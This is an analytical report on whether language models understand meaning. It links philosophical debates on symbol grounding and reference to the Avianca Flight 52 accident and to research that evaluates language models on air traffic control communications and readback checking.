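The worry behind the octopus thought experiment is older than language models. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Each unfamiliar string of characters leads to another, in what Harnad calls a merry-go-round. The task is difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Harnad thinks scholars manage something similar when they decipher ancient languages because they can draw on a first language and on experience of the world. He thinks the task is impossible for someone with no first language,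 and that a machine that only manipulates symbols is in much the same position. The symbol grounding problem is how such a machine's symbols could have a meaning of their own, instead of only the meaning people give them when they read them.

Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A person who looks at horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, and can tell one horse from another by comparing these copies. To recognise something as a horse, the person must also detect the features that distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and anything else they might be confused with. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn to do this from examples. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded, "zebra" can be defined as "horse" and "stripes" together, and someone who has never seen a zebra could use that definition to recognise the first one they met.

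So on Harnad's account, people can learn most of their vocabulary from other words, provided they have grounded a basic stock in some other way, but O has no such stock. By contrast, a machine controlling air traffic that could pick out aircraft on radar and tell which of two was higher might learn "conflict" from a definition.

Harnad also proposed a largely behavioural test for grounding, in which the machine must discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He admitted that passing would not guarantee subjective meaning, but he thought that a machine whose abilities matched a person's in scale was as close as anyone could hope to get.

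### Meaning as a word's place among other words

O overhears every use that A and B make of a word, which is far more than a dictionary entry would tell it. Linguists have suggested since the 1950s that words in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea known as the distributional hypothesis. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how language models put it to use. A model breaks the probability of a text into one factor for each word:

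P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

Here x₁ is the first word and x_T is the last. Each factor is the probability of a word given all the words before it. After "climb flight level two one", a model trained on radio transcripts would give "zero" a high probability and "coconut" almost none. As it learns to predict, the model places words with similar uses close together on the map that Nonzero described. It also adjusts these positions, or vectors, to the context, so "play" gets a different vector in "the children play" than in "theatrical play".

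Some philosophers hold that a word's meaning is its role among other words. On inferential-role accounts, knowing what "above" means includes knowing that if Speedbird 123 is above another jet, that jet is below Speedbird 123. Text is full of such inferences. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* takes a similar view, based on Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use. If you subtract the vector for "male" from the one for "king" and add the one for "female", the nearest word is "queen". The paper treats such sums as a sign that models have moved from syntax to semantics.

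In *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, Miracchi Titus (2024) disagrees. Training shapes these vectors to capture which words appear near each other, so they mainly record similarities of position in text. She argues that a system has semantic understanding only if the meanings of its internal states help explain its behavior. She calls this the Functioning Criterion. She thinks language models probably fail it because the statistics of text already explain their success. People place words according to what they mean, and the models "piggyback" on the resulting patterns.

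Her criterion concerns a model's internal state, so good answers alone cannot settle whether the model meets it. She thinks experiments on a network's internal workings could provide evidence, though she found one such analysis of BERT, a language model from 2018, unconvincing. Other researchers have since looked inside trained networks for representations of a game board and of a city's streets.

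"Climb" and "descend" show how much text can teach and where doubt remains. The two words appear in nearly the same contexts, so a crude measure of similarity makes them almost synonyms, which would be disastrous in an air traffic controller. A better model would learn that the level after "climb" is higher than the aircraft's present one and the level after "descend" is lower, and could then use both words correctly. But if "higher" and "lower" are only words to the model, it may know that they are opposites without knowing which one leads away from the ground. A defender of inferential roles can reply that there is nothing more to know, because a learner who can say that aircraft climb after take-off, and that the air gets thinner as they do, already knows which way is up.

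This reply supports the functional notion of understanding, at least for work done in words. It supports the semantic notion only for people who accept that meaning consists in such roles. Anyone who thinks that understanding "bear" requires connecting the word to actual bears will want reference as well. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues that critics go wrong by using "understanding" loosely, as though it named a single thing. It argues that text is obviously enough for structural knowledge of a language, while acting in the world also takes motor skills and a way of connecting them to words.

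Some evidence suggests that the structure of text mirrors the structure of things. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a single linear transformation maps word vectors from a model trained on text close to the vectors for matching pictures from a separate model trained on images. The paper concludes that text carries an implicit grounding.

But somebody has to find the matrix. Researchers often start from known pairs, such as the word "bear" and photographs of bears, and O has no such pairs. If a few pairs are enough, O is rather like Harnad's codebreakers. It has already learned much of what it needs from the text, but it still needs some link to things outside the text.

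### Reference inherited from other speakers

Other philosophers think O can refer to coconuts without any direct contact with them. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name and pass it on, and eventually a stranger can use it to refer to that person while knowing almost nothing about them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, extends this account to words like "zebra". A speaker can talk about zebras because she belongs to a chain of communication that started with zebras. On this view, it is a mistake to look for reference in the calculations inside a neural network, because they do not determine what its words are about.

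*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) argues that the same history may be enough for language models' words to refer. A model trains on strings of text, but those strings came from people who had seen bears, or who had learned the word from others who had. Putnam's ant traced Churchill's likeness in the sand by accident, whereas a model produces the name "Churchill" because people wrote about him.

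If this is right, the octopus's "bear" refers to bears as soon as O picks the word up from A and B, but A gets no better advice as a result. Inherited reference therefore supports one part of the semantic notion, that the words are about something, but not the functional notion. A machine that told an aircraft to descend into a mountain would refer to that aircraft just as successfully as a good controller would. Inherited reference also leaves open whether O grasps what the words are about. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts that models inherit reference but argues that a causal chain alone is not enough, because it does not explain how anything inside the model lets that reference guide its behaviour.

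Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, try to identify what else a model needs. They separate five things that researchers call grounding (referential, sensorimotor, relational, communicative and epistemic) and argue that the referential kind is at issue. They think some language models have it, particularly models fine-tuned with human feedback. In this training, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. People often prefer true answers, so facts about the world can shape what the model's internal states do.

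Schüle doubts that such training makes much difference, arguing that it mainly controls a model's output and that earlier GPT models showed similar abilities without it. But Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument depends on the history that connects a model's states to the world, and two models with similar abilities could have different histories. Miracchi Titus has a more direct objection, as she does not think ChatGPT's fine-tuning changed its inner workings enough to meet her criterion.

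### Adding pictures, radar and action

Suppose O gets a screen that shows both islands while A and B exchange messages. O could then learn which animal they call a bear and what they do with sticks. Bender and Koller could accept this, since they claimed only that form alone is not enough to learn meaning.

It is less clear that pictures are what matters. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system can have referential grounding without images or a body, and that having either one does not guarantee it. Miracchi Titus extends her objection to DALL-E, a program that generates pictures from descriptions. In her view, a model that learns which captions go with which images has only learned more statistics. Someone who accepts Harnad's test can say that if a machine can pick out bears, tell them apart and describe them, its use of "bear" meets the semantic notion as well as the functional one.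 Miracchi Titus could grant the machine these abilities and still deny that it understands the word.

A machine that directs aircraft would need radar more than photographs. To pass Harnad's test for the call sign "Speedbird 123", it would have to follow that aircraft through a turn and notice if the aircraft failed to climb.

### Asking about the bear again

Commercial chatbots can now answer A's question with sensible advice about bears and sticks. Guerzhoy takes the octopus to stand for systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and if Bender and Koller meant the same, these answers count against their example.

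*A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* had already explained how O might succeed. In its example, O also taps a second cable, between islanders C and D. C's island has hundreds of angry bears. C is a survival expert who keeps them off every day with a couple of sticks, and she reports her methods to D. O could pass C's advice on to A without ever having seen a bear. It would need more text on a different subject, but no new kind of input. The author expects to be able to find suitable training text for any other example Bender and Koller might offer.

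That promise is a little too easy, because finding the right text after hearing the question resembles the work of Block's programmers, except that they had to finish before the conversation began. C's methods may also fail if A's sticks are rotten. Still, C and D show that the bear was a poor test, because it measured whether O had come across the subject before, and a model trained on much of the internet has processed many texts about bears and about smoke in the cockpit.

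A fairer test would use an emergency that nobody has written about. Examiners could combine two unusual failures that no accident report describes together, and set them in a fictional sector like Medway with a new layout. If the model had also trained on images or human feedback, as many leading models now do, success would not show what can be learned from text alone. It would still be good evidence of functional understanding.

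Bender and Koller could keep their definition of meaning whatever the results, but if O can answer every question as well as B, their claim becomes much like Searle's. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception* would drop the definition, because a link between words and things that never makes a difference to conversation may not be part of meaning.

Freire and colleagues give a reason for caution that doesn't depend on that definition. Cappelen and Dever hold that the impression of talking to a real speaker soon fades with ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, but survives long exchanges with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance may only strengthen the illusion, and that models can become less accurate as a conversation goes on. A controller's shift is a long series of conversations, so a machine that handles an emergency well in its first five minutes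 would also have to be tested on another one hours later.

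## Avianca Flight 52: what it took to understand the words

On the evening of 25 January 1990, controllers near New York heard the crew of Avianca Flight 52, a Colombian airliner, say that they were running out of fuel, and replied each time with an ordinary instruction. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The controllers replied this way even though they knew what fuel was, whereas Bender and Koller's octopus fails in an emergency because it cannot connect words with bears and sticks.

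### Three holds and a missed approach

The Boeing 707 left Medellín at 15:08 for John F. Kennedy airport, a flight that should have taken 4 hours 40 minutes. The flight plan called for 6 hours 8 minutes of fuel, and the aircraft carried some extra. Bad weather had slowed landings at Kennedy, so controllers made the flight circle in three places on the way north, for 19, 29 and 29 minutes. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) reconstructs the accident from radio and cockpit recordings.

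While the plane was in its third hold, 39 nautical miles south of Kennedy, a controller told the crew to expect to wait until 21:05. Earlier estimates had been 20:30 and 20:39. The first officer spoke to controllers in English and repeated their instructions to the captain in Spanish. The table shows what the first officer said about fuel from then on.

| Time | First officer's words | Minutes until the first engine stopped | Controller's response |
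|---|---|---|---|
| 20:44 | "I think we need priority" | 48 | Asks how long the flight can hold, and which other airport it could use |
| 20:46 | Boston, but "we can't do it now", "we run out of fuel now" | 46 | Clears the flight to Kennedy |
| 21:24 | "we'll try once again we're running out of fuel" | 8½ | "Okay" |
| 21:25 | "we're running out of fuel sir" | 7½ | "Okay", and a new heading |
| 21:30 | "we just running out of fuel" | 2 | Another heading |
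| 21:32 | "lost two engines and we need priority please" | 0 | Another heading, and clearance for the approach |

At 20:46 a second controller was also listening. Just as the first officer began to explain that they could no longer reach Boston, this controller phoned approach control, the unit that guides aircraft towards the runway, to ask it to take the flight. He later told investigators that he had not heard all of the reply about Boston. He told approach control that Avianca could hold for only five more minutes, but did not mention the request for priority. Approach control therefore treated the flight as routine, and at 20:54 had it fly a full circle to make room for other traffic.

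The crew thought they were getting special treatment. "They already know that we are in bad condition," the flight engineer said at 21:09, then added, "they are giving us priority." At 21:23, after struggling with a wind that changed sharply with height, the captain abandoned the landing without having seen the runway. He told the first officer to "tell them we are in emergency." The first officer told the tower that they would try again and were running out of fuel, but he never used the word "emergency" on the radio. When the captain asked whether he had passed on the message, he said yes.

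At 21:26 the approach controller said he would take the aircraft about 15 miles northeast before turning it back, and asked, "Is that fine with you and your fuel?" The first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." Six minutes later the engines began to stop. Approach control told the tower that Avianca had lost an engine and added, "we're trying to find out why". At 21:34 the controller asked the crew if they had enough fuel to reach the airport. By about then the 707 had hit a hillside at Cove Neck, Long Island. It did not catch fire, because it had almost no fuel left.

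### From words to fuel, minutes and miles

Each reply suited the form of what the first officer had just said. He asked for priority while holding, and a controller let him leave the hold. He said he would try again, and a controller gave him a heading for another try. But no controller took into account that the aircraft could not fly another long approach. A listener had to make three inferences to work that out.

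The first step was to infer the state of the fuel from the words. Taken with the remark about Boston, "We run out of fuel now" meant that the crew no longer had enough fuel to go elsewhere and had to land at Kennedy. The sentence alone did not make this clear. It was not literally true, since the aircraft could fly for another 46 minutes, and every aircraft in the air is in some sense running out of fuel.

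Next, the listener had to get from fuel to minutes:

time left = usable fuel ÷ rate of fuel use.

The 707 used about 80,500 pounds of fuel in 6 hours 26 minutes, or just over 200 pounds a minute on average. At that rate, 2,000 pounds would last a little less than ten minutes. The controllers knew neither how much fuel was left nor how fast the aircraft was using it. The first officer spoke of running out of fuel when 46 minutes remained and again when eight remained, so even with a perfect command of English, the controllers would have had to ask how long he had.

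The last inference was from the minutes of fuel left to the route the aircraft could still fly. At 180 knots, a speed controllers had assigned earlier, flying 15 nautical miles out and 15 back takes ten minutes. When the controller proposed roughly that, the first engine to fail had six minutes of fuel left. The NTSB thought the accident might already have been inevitable after the missed approach. The same reasoning would have been more useful in the third hold, when Kennedy was 13 minutes away in a straight line at 180 knots, plus some time to line up with the runway. With routine handling, the flight took 36 minutes to get there.

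The controller's question about fuel shows that he connected fuel with distance. He left the calculation to the crew, which was reasonable because only they could read the gauges, but he accepted an answer without a number.

On the inferential-role view of meaning, drawing consequences like these is part of understanding "we're running out of fuel". Nobody draws every consequence of a sentence, and a passenger could understand this one without knowing how long an approach takes. A controller needs to draw more of them, because controllers choose routes that aircraft must be able to fly. The functional notion of understanding allows for this difference because it depends on correct responses in the situations that matter for the job.

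### Did the controllers misunderstand?

One reading of the accident is that the controllers understood the language but didn't recognize the situation. NTSB member Jim Burnett voted against adopting the report because he thought it dealt inadequately with the controllers' part in the accident. Among other failings, he noted that the tower controller had not passed on the first officer's remark about fuel. Colombia's aviation authority also complained that the tower had attached no special meaning to the remark. Within a month of the accident, the NTSB had urged the FAA to brief all controllers on asking crews to clarify ambiguous messages that might indicate an emergency. On this reading, safe control requires understanding what words imply about an aircraft in the air, so a machine that merely matched suitable replies to remarks would repeat the mistake.

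But the Board's majority found that the controllers had acted properly, given what they had heard. They had wrongly inferred from the crew's words "five minutes" that the flight would have to leave for Boston in five minutes unless Kennedy could accept it. Once Kennedy accepted the flight, they thought they had dealt with the request for priority. The controller on the phone had missed part of the message about Boston, and his colleague did not check that he had passed the message on.

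The Board attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had not managed their fuel adequately or told controllers that they had an emergency. It listed several contributing factors, including the FAA's poor management of traffic into Kennedy and the lack of standard, understandable terms for low fuel.

The word "priority" was especially easy to misunderstand. Boeing's bulletins told crews who were very low on fuel to request "priority handling". An Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors, whom Boeing had trained, had the impression that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same thing to controllers. The controllers told investigators that they would respond immediately to "Mayday", "pan-pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" required no specific response. The first officer and the controllers therefore each had some reason for their conflicting beliefs about whether he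 had asked for emergency handling.

### Fixed phrases instead of interpretation

The other reading is that the crew and controllers needed a better procedure, so that less would depend on how a tired pilot worded a request. The NTSB recommended that the FAA and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) agree on a glossary of terms for low fuel. It suggested, for example, that "emergency low fuel" could mean the tanks would be dry in 20 minutes. Christopher Hart, another Board member, argued that suitable terms already existed. Pilots could say "Mayday" or "emergency", and these pilots had not done so. "Minimum fuel" was also in use in the United States, and Avianca's own route manual explained it.

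ICAO's new standards took effect on 15 November 2012, nearly 23 years after the accident. *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a leaflet from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, describes three steps. First, when unexpected events threaten the fuel reserves, the captain asks controllers what delays to expect. Second, once committed to landing at a particular airport, the captain declares "minimum fuel" if any change to the clearance might mean landing with less than the final reserve, which for a jet is enough fuel to hold for 30 minutes at 1,500 feet. This declaration does not entitle the flight to priority. Third, if the captain expects to land with less than the final reserve even at the nearest safe airport, the captain calls "Mayday, Mayday, Mayday, fuel".

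By these definitions, Flight 52 had at least reached "minimum fuel" when it left the third hold. If the crew had known that the trip to the runway would take 36 of their remaining 46 minutes, they would have had good reason to call "Mayday".

The fixed phrases divide up the three inferences. The pilots, who have the gauges, work out how many minutes of fuel they have left, compare this with the route, and use the phrase to tell the controller the result. The FAA tells pilots who need priority because of low fuel to declare an emergency and report their remaining fuel in minutes. When a pilot declares "minimum fuel", the FAA requires the controller to inform the next facility and watch for anything that might delay the flight. In 1990, the controllers at the hold did not tell approach control that Flight 52 had a fuel problem.

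Fixed phrases still need interpretation. In 2018 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that pilots and controllers had frequently misunderstood and misused the "minimum fuel" declaration. Even when a pilot used the phrase correctly, the controller might have to decide how much help to give. In a post on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, av8boy (2008) quoted a note in the FAA's order to controllers that left this decision to "common sense and good judgment".

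### Putting a machine in the controller's place

Suppose a machine had been handling Flight 52, and had responded to fuel problems only when it recognised a standard phrase. If the first officer had said "Mayday, fuel", the machine could have given the flight the shortest safe route and alerted every controller further along. The word "priority" would have caused no confusion, and a machine that recorded every transmission would not have missed half a sentence while making a phone call. But the first officer used none of the standard phrases, so the machine would have handled the flight as routine until the plane crashed.

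It would help to add a simple rule that whenever a crew mentions fuel without using a standard phrase, the machine asks whether they are declaring an emergency and how many minutes of fuel they have. *Fuel Emergencies* (2025), on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, gives human controllers similar advice for when a pilot says "fuel emergency". The rule would have prompted these questions at 20:46, when there was still time for a direct approach. It would also have made the machine ask again after "I guess so", because that answer does not give a number of minutes. A program could do this without understanding fuel, just as a readback checker can work without understanding hills. On a night with many aircraft holding, it would question some crews unnecessarily, but each question takes only a few seconds.

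The number of minutes might still be wrong. Investigators calculated that Flight 52's total fuel gauge showed about 2,700 pounds when the electrical power failed, although the tanks were practically empty. That error was within the gauge's tolerance. At the flight's average rate of use, 2,700 pounds would have lasted 13 minutes, so a machine that relied on the gauge might have approved the fatal route. Boeing had allowed for such errors by recommending that crews land with at least 7,000 pounds showing, and the machine's designers would have to allow for them too.

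Remarks that nobody has listed are harder to plan for. A crew might say "we can't go round again" without mentioning fuel. The FAA's *Chapter 10. Emergencies* requires controllers who believe there is an emergency to treat it as one, even if the pilot has not said "Mayday" or "pan-pan". The FAA's earlier *Air Traffic Control* (2014) required this even if they were only in doubt. The designers of a machine would have to decide how likely an emergency must be before the machine acts, and the two wordings suggest different answers.

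The current chapter also says that it cannot prescribe specific procedures, because emergencies vary infinitely. The FAA's *JO 7110.65BB* (2025) requires controllers to use their best judgement in situations that its rules do not cover. No finite list of phrases can meet that requirement, because whoever wrote the list, like the programmers of Block's machine, would have had to think of every remark in advance.

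An aerospace engineer who had led a study of controller staffing for the US National Academies made a similar point on CNN around early 2024. The engineer argued that technology can do only what its designers planned for, and described a pilot whose instruments could not confirm that the landing gear was down. The controller had the pilot fly low past the tower so they could look at the wheels. The argument applies well to a machine with a list of phrases, but less clearly to a language model, because its designers do not list the sentences it can answer. Researchers have begun to test how well language models process radio speech.

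### What the semantic notion adds

We can describe all the inferences that Flight 52 required in functional terms. A controller has to recognise that a remark may indicate a shortage of fuel, ask how much is left, and allow for errors in the answer. The controller must then reject any route that would take too long and tell whoever handles the flight next about the shortage. A machine that did this reliably, even when pilots used unexpected words, would understand talk about fuel in the functional sense.

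Someone who holds the semantic notion can object that only a person who knows what fuel is could have written that description. Such a person can also work out that circling uses fuel, or that an engine failure may be connected to an earlier remark about running out. This is a good reason to expect flexible behaviour from people who understand what words mean. But approach control had twice heard the first officer say that he was running out of fuel, and after two engines stopped it was still trying to find out why. Everyone there knew what "fuel" referred to, which made the inference possible but did not ensure that anyone would make it in time.

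The semantic notion does draw attention to the fact that the crew's words were about the fuel in the tanks. The gauge reading could be consistent with everything the crew and controllers said, and the engines would still stop when the fuel ran out. Anyone testing a machine should therefore check its conclusions against the actual state of the aircraft, not just its replies against what controllers usually say. People who prefer the functional notion can accept this too, because a response that sends an aircraft on a route it cannot complete is incorrect. They would still disagree with defenders of the semantic notion about whether the machine means anything when it asks "How many minutes of fuel do you have?" even though the crew could answer the question either way.

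## Language models on the controllers' frequency

Most radio calls are easier to interpret than those from Avianca Flight 52. A crew usually repeats a level, a heading or a frequency, in words that everyone listening has heard many times that day. Researchers saw that this regularity might let a machine follow the conversation, and in the early 1980s one of them did surprisingly well with programs that contained almost no grammar.

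### Filling in the blanks

Pierre Falzon of INRIA, France's national computing research institute, completed *Understanding a Technical Language* (1984) at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. The study started from two sets of real messages. One was the English part of 20 hours of recordings at a French control centre, and the other came from four one-hour flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco.

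Controllers can phrase the same instruction in several ways, such as "climb level 330", "climb flight level 330" and "climb 330". Falzon therefore wrote a schema for each type of message. A schema is a frame with slots for the information that such a message carries, similar to Schank's restaurant script, which supplied what the hamburger story left out. The table shows how "climb level 230" fills the schema for a change of level.

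| Slot | What the schema allows | What goes in | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension | Vertical | Vertical | "climb" |
| What changes | Level | Level | "climb" |
| Direction | Up or down | Up | "climb" |
| From | Present level or a stated one | Present level | "climb" |
| To | A stated level | 230 | "230" |
| When | Now, or at the pilot's discretion | Now | Default |

The program reads one word at a time. "Climb" opens the schema and fills four slots. "Level" adds nothing, because "climb" has already shown that the message concerns a level. The number goes into the slot for the new level. One slot is still empty at the end of the message, so the program fills it with the default, "now".

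Other messages require inference. With "Leave 230 for 290", the program has to infer from the numbers whether the aircraft should go up or down. Another program then turns the filled schemata into a plan. Suppose an aircraft is at level 330 and the controller says "cross Fillmore at or above 240 maintain 200", without using the word "descend". The program concludes that the aircraft must descend to 200, that the pilot may choose when and how to descend as far as 240, and that the standard rules apply from there.

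Falzon thought programs this simple could handle so much because controllers' language is so restricted. Most messages begin with a command word such as "climb" or "turn", which tells the listener what information to expect. Each word has one meaning, so "climb" always refers to an aircraft's height, whereas in ordinary English prices can climb too. The programs could skip any word that was missing from their dictionary. Falzon compared the language to the commands people type into a computer.

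He was uneasy about calling this understanding. He wrote that the system could be said to understand because it produced sensible plans of action, but that the output of the programs that read the messages did not meet "an intuitive criterion of 'intelligence'". He still called them "understanding programs" for lack of a better name. They had a fair claim to that name under the functional notion of understanding, but only within a very small range of situations. They took typed messages to a single aircraft and had no information about its exact position. So when a controller told the crew to intercept a track, the programs could not work out whether the aircraft had to turn or would meet the track on its present heading.

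### One wrong word in ten

Falzon could tell which messages his programs handled because he had written the dictionary and the schemata. A large language model accepts any wording, and its users have to test it to find out what it gets right, so the choice of measure matters a great deal.

Suppose a controller says "Speedbird one two three climb flight level two one zero" and a machine transcribes "climb" as "descend". Nine of the ten words are right, but the instruction is reversed. Engineers usually judge speech recognition by its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Here it is 10 per cent. It would also be 10 per cent if the machine had instead left out "flight", which would not change what the pilot did.

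Chang, Guleria and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control*, propose a score that weights errors by their consequences. They asked five tower controllers in Beijing to rate how much it matters when a listener misses or misinterprets each kind of information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the callsign came out at 1.00, a runway at 0.95, a radio frequency at 0.30 and a greeting at 0.05. The researchers also classed each type of action as high, medium or low risk. The score for one message is

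score = *r* × (weight of the critical items the machine got right ÷ weight of all the critical items).

If the machine identifies the type of action correctly, *r* is 1. If it doesn't, *r* is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

Chang and colleagues tested messages to aircraft on the ground, so their list of actions doesn't include climbing. To apply their method to Speedbird 123, this report treats "climb" and "descend" as two separate high-risk actions. The critical items are the callsign, with a weight of 1.00, and the level, with a weight of 0.95, which the controllers gave to a runway. The last column of the table uses the researchers' stricter version, in which any error in the action or a critical item reduces the score to zero.

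| What the machine wrote | Word error rate | Weighted score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every word correct | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| "flight" left out | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| "two two zero" for the level | 10% | 0.51 | 0 |
| "one two four" in the callsign | 10% | 0.49 | 0 |
| "descend" for "climb" | 10% | 0 | 0 |

The weighted score detects the reversal, which the word error rate hides. But the same mistake can score zero or 0.67, depending on how the designers divide up the messages. In Falzon's schema, climbing and descending are a single action with the direction in a slot. If the direction also had a weight of 0.95, a machine that wrongly heard "descend" would still have the action, the callsign and the level right, and would score 1.95 ÷ 2.90, or 0.67.

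### What the models got right at Changi

The messages came from three ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi airport in March 2025. Chang and colleagues annotated 1,000 of them, about 1.2 hours of talk, with the help of a controller and a commercial pilot. Nearly half were high-risk messages, such as instructions to taxi, hold or give way. Eleven language models had to identify the speaker, the action and the details in each message. They received a correct transcript and a description of the categories, but no worked examples.

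Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest weighted score, 0.69. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the highest strict score, 0.42, getting the action and all the critical items right in about two messages out of five. The better models usually identified callsigns correctly but had more trouble with runways and with conditions attached to an instruction. Some of the weaker models got fewer than one runway in five right.

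The results were far worse when the recordings also had to be transcribed by machine. The researchers ran them through several general-purpose speech recognisers and gave the transcripts to GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. Its weighted score fell from 0.45 on correct transcripts to 0.07 or less, and its strict score fell to zero. Transcription errors evidently ruined the details that the score depends on.

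These figures probably understate what a purpose-built system could do. Nobody had adapted the recognisers or the language models to aviation, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. The format may also explain some of the shortfall. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.41 at telling pilots from controllers, while random guessing would score about 0.5. A below-chance score on a question with two answers probably means that the model was defaulting to the wrong one, which a few examples might have corrected.

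### Understanding or risk?

The score measures risk in the sense that its weights describe the setting in which the machine works. If Beijing's controllers had rated greetings above runways, every model's score would have changed even though the models stayed the same.

Someone who holds the functional notion of understanding can still find Chang and colleagues' work useful, because that notion doesn't specify which situations matter, and their work quantifies this. On the functional notion, a model that gets every "good morning" right but confuses runways understands ground control badly, even if its word error rate is very low. On the semantic notion, a high score would still only be evidence of understanding.

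The score is not a very good measure of risk either. If a controller tells a crew to hold and the machine files the message as "unknown", it scores zero, just as it would if it reported an instruction to taxi. On a real frequency, a listener who misses an instruction can ask the speaker to repeat it, which takes a few seconds, whereas an aircraft that taxis when it should hold may end up in front of another. The penalty is also too small when a machine turns a greeting into a clearance to taxi. It loses only a fifth of the marks, because the formula bases the penalty on the risk of what the speaker actually said.

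Both faults suggest a better test of whether the machine itself distinguishes serious errors from trivial ones. Testers could add noise to the recordings and see when the machine asks for a repeat. A good controller ignores a garbled "good day" but asks for a repeat rather than guess between "climb" and "descend". If the machine did the same, this would show that the difference in consequences affected its behaviour, which weighting the errors afterwards cannot show.

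### How often readbacks go wrong

A machine that only checks readbacks has an easier job, since the controller has already said what the pilot should repeat. Arguments for building one often begin with an alarming statistic. For example, in their *SCOPE* abstract, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) link readback anomalies to approximately 80 per cent of aviation incidents.

That figure is broader, since the paper's own introduction attributes the 80 per cent to miscommunication in general. SKYbrary's *Pilot-Controller Communications (OGHFA BN)* (2022), apparently the source, applies it to incorrect or incomplete communication between pilots and controllers, and illustrates it with a survey of reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers submit these reports voluntarily, so the reports are not a random sample of incidents.

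Such a category can include a wide range of problems. In an earlier NASA study, *Information Transfer Problems in the Aviation System*, Billings and Cheaney (1981) present an analysis of 12,373 of these reports, 73 per cent of which described some problem in passing on information. In 37 per cent of the problems nobody had sent the message, so the pilot could not have read it back wrongly. The recipient missed or misunderstood the message in only 11 per cent. The Flight Safety Foundation (1997) gave lower figures for faulty communication as a whole, which it said caused or contributed to 27 per cent of confirmed operational errors and 40 per cent of pilot deviations.

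Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, put the readback error rate at 1 to 4 per cent and the rate of undetected errors at 40 to 60 per cent. If the first figure is a share of all readbacks and the second a share of the wrong ones, then between 4 and 24 readbacks in every thousand contain a mistake that nobody catches. Most of these mistakes will do no harm, but a busy frequency carries many readbacks, and the pilot who flew into the hillside had made such a mistake.

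Understanding the language doesn't prevent such mistakes, and may even contribute to them. Billings and Cheaney describe pilots who hear the clearance they expect instead of the one given, and controllers who then mishear the incorrect readback as correct. In an example from SKYbrary, a crew told to keep a heading of 280 degrees takes the instruction as a clearance to flight level 280. In Falzon's terms, the crew has put the right number into the wrong schema. A machine that compared the clearance and readback item by item would have no such expectations to bias the comparison, although a speech recogniser that favours likely words could make much the same error.

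### A machine that checks readbacks

SCOPE, the monitor that Deng and colleagues built, uses real exchanges between controllers and pilots in China, which trained controllers transcribed. It sorts each pair of messages into one of five classes: correct, incorrect, incomplete or non-standard readback, or "unknown" if the second message isn't a readback.

SCOPE first uses a small classifier, trained on 2,456 examples, to guess the pair's class. The classifier also measures how far the pair is from the readbacks in its training data, and labels the pair unknown if the distance is too great. The system then finds similar past exchanges, up to four from each class, and gives them to a language model along with the classifier's guess. The model identifies each message's purpose and details, such as callsign and level, and compares the two sets before it decides. Falzon's programs did something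 similar, but they needed someone to write a dictionary.

On 1,140 test pairs, SCOPE chose the right class 91 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for the classifier alone. The language model helped most with incorrect readbacks, raising the share that the system identified from 72 to 91 per cent. In one case a controller gave a heading of 330 and the pilot read back "30". The classifier passed the readback, probably because the two messages were otherwise alike, but the language model caught the error.

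The language model needed the help too. Without the classifier or any examples, it scored 47.98 per cent, exactly what it would have got by calling every readback correct. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is also consistent with it calling them all correct. A program that compared characters using hand-written rules scored only 26 per cent. Comparing the digits would have caught the error before the hillside crash, but a practical checker must also recognise that a readback can be correct even if the pilot drops a few words or changes their order.

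Deng and colleagues also report that SCOPE corrected 96.6 per cent of faulty readbacks, but the correction takes almost no further work once the system has noticed an error. The correct readback is nearly always the controller's own instruction with the callsign moved to the end. For example, "Speedbird 123, climb flight level two one zero" becomes "climb flight level two one zero, Speedbird 123".

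A more serious weakness is that the researchers made the faulty readbacks themselves. Real ones are too rare to collect in large numbers, so the researchers altered correct ones by changing a number, removing an item or rewording them. The results therefore show only that SCOPE can find the kinds of error its designers thought of. Mancoridis and colleagues described a similar problem with exams, which catch the misunderstandings examiners expect.

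The artificial mixture of test pairs understates the problem of false alarms, because fewer than half the pairs were correct readbacks, whereas nearly all readbacks on a real frequency are correct. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 readbacks in 1,000 are wrong, and that a monitor catches 19 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones. The controller would get 49 false alarms and 19 real ones, and might soon start to ignore all of them.

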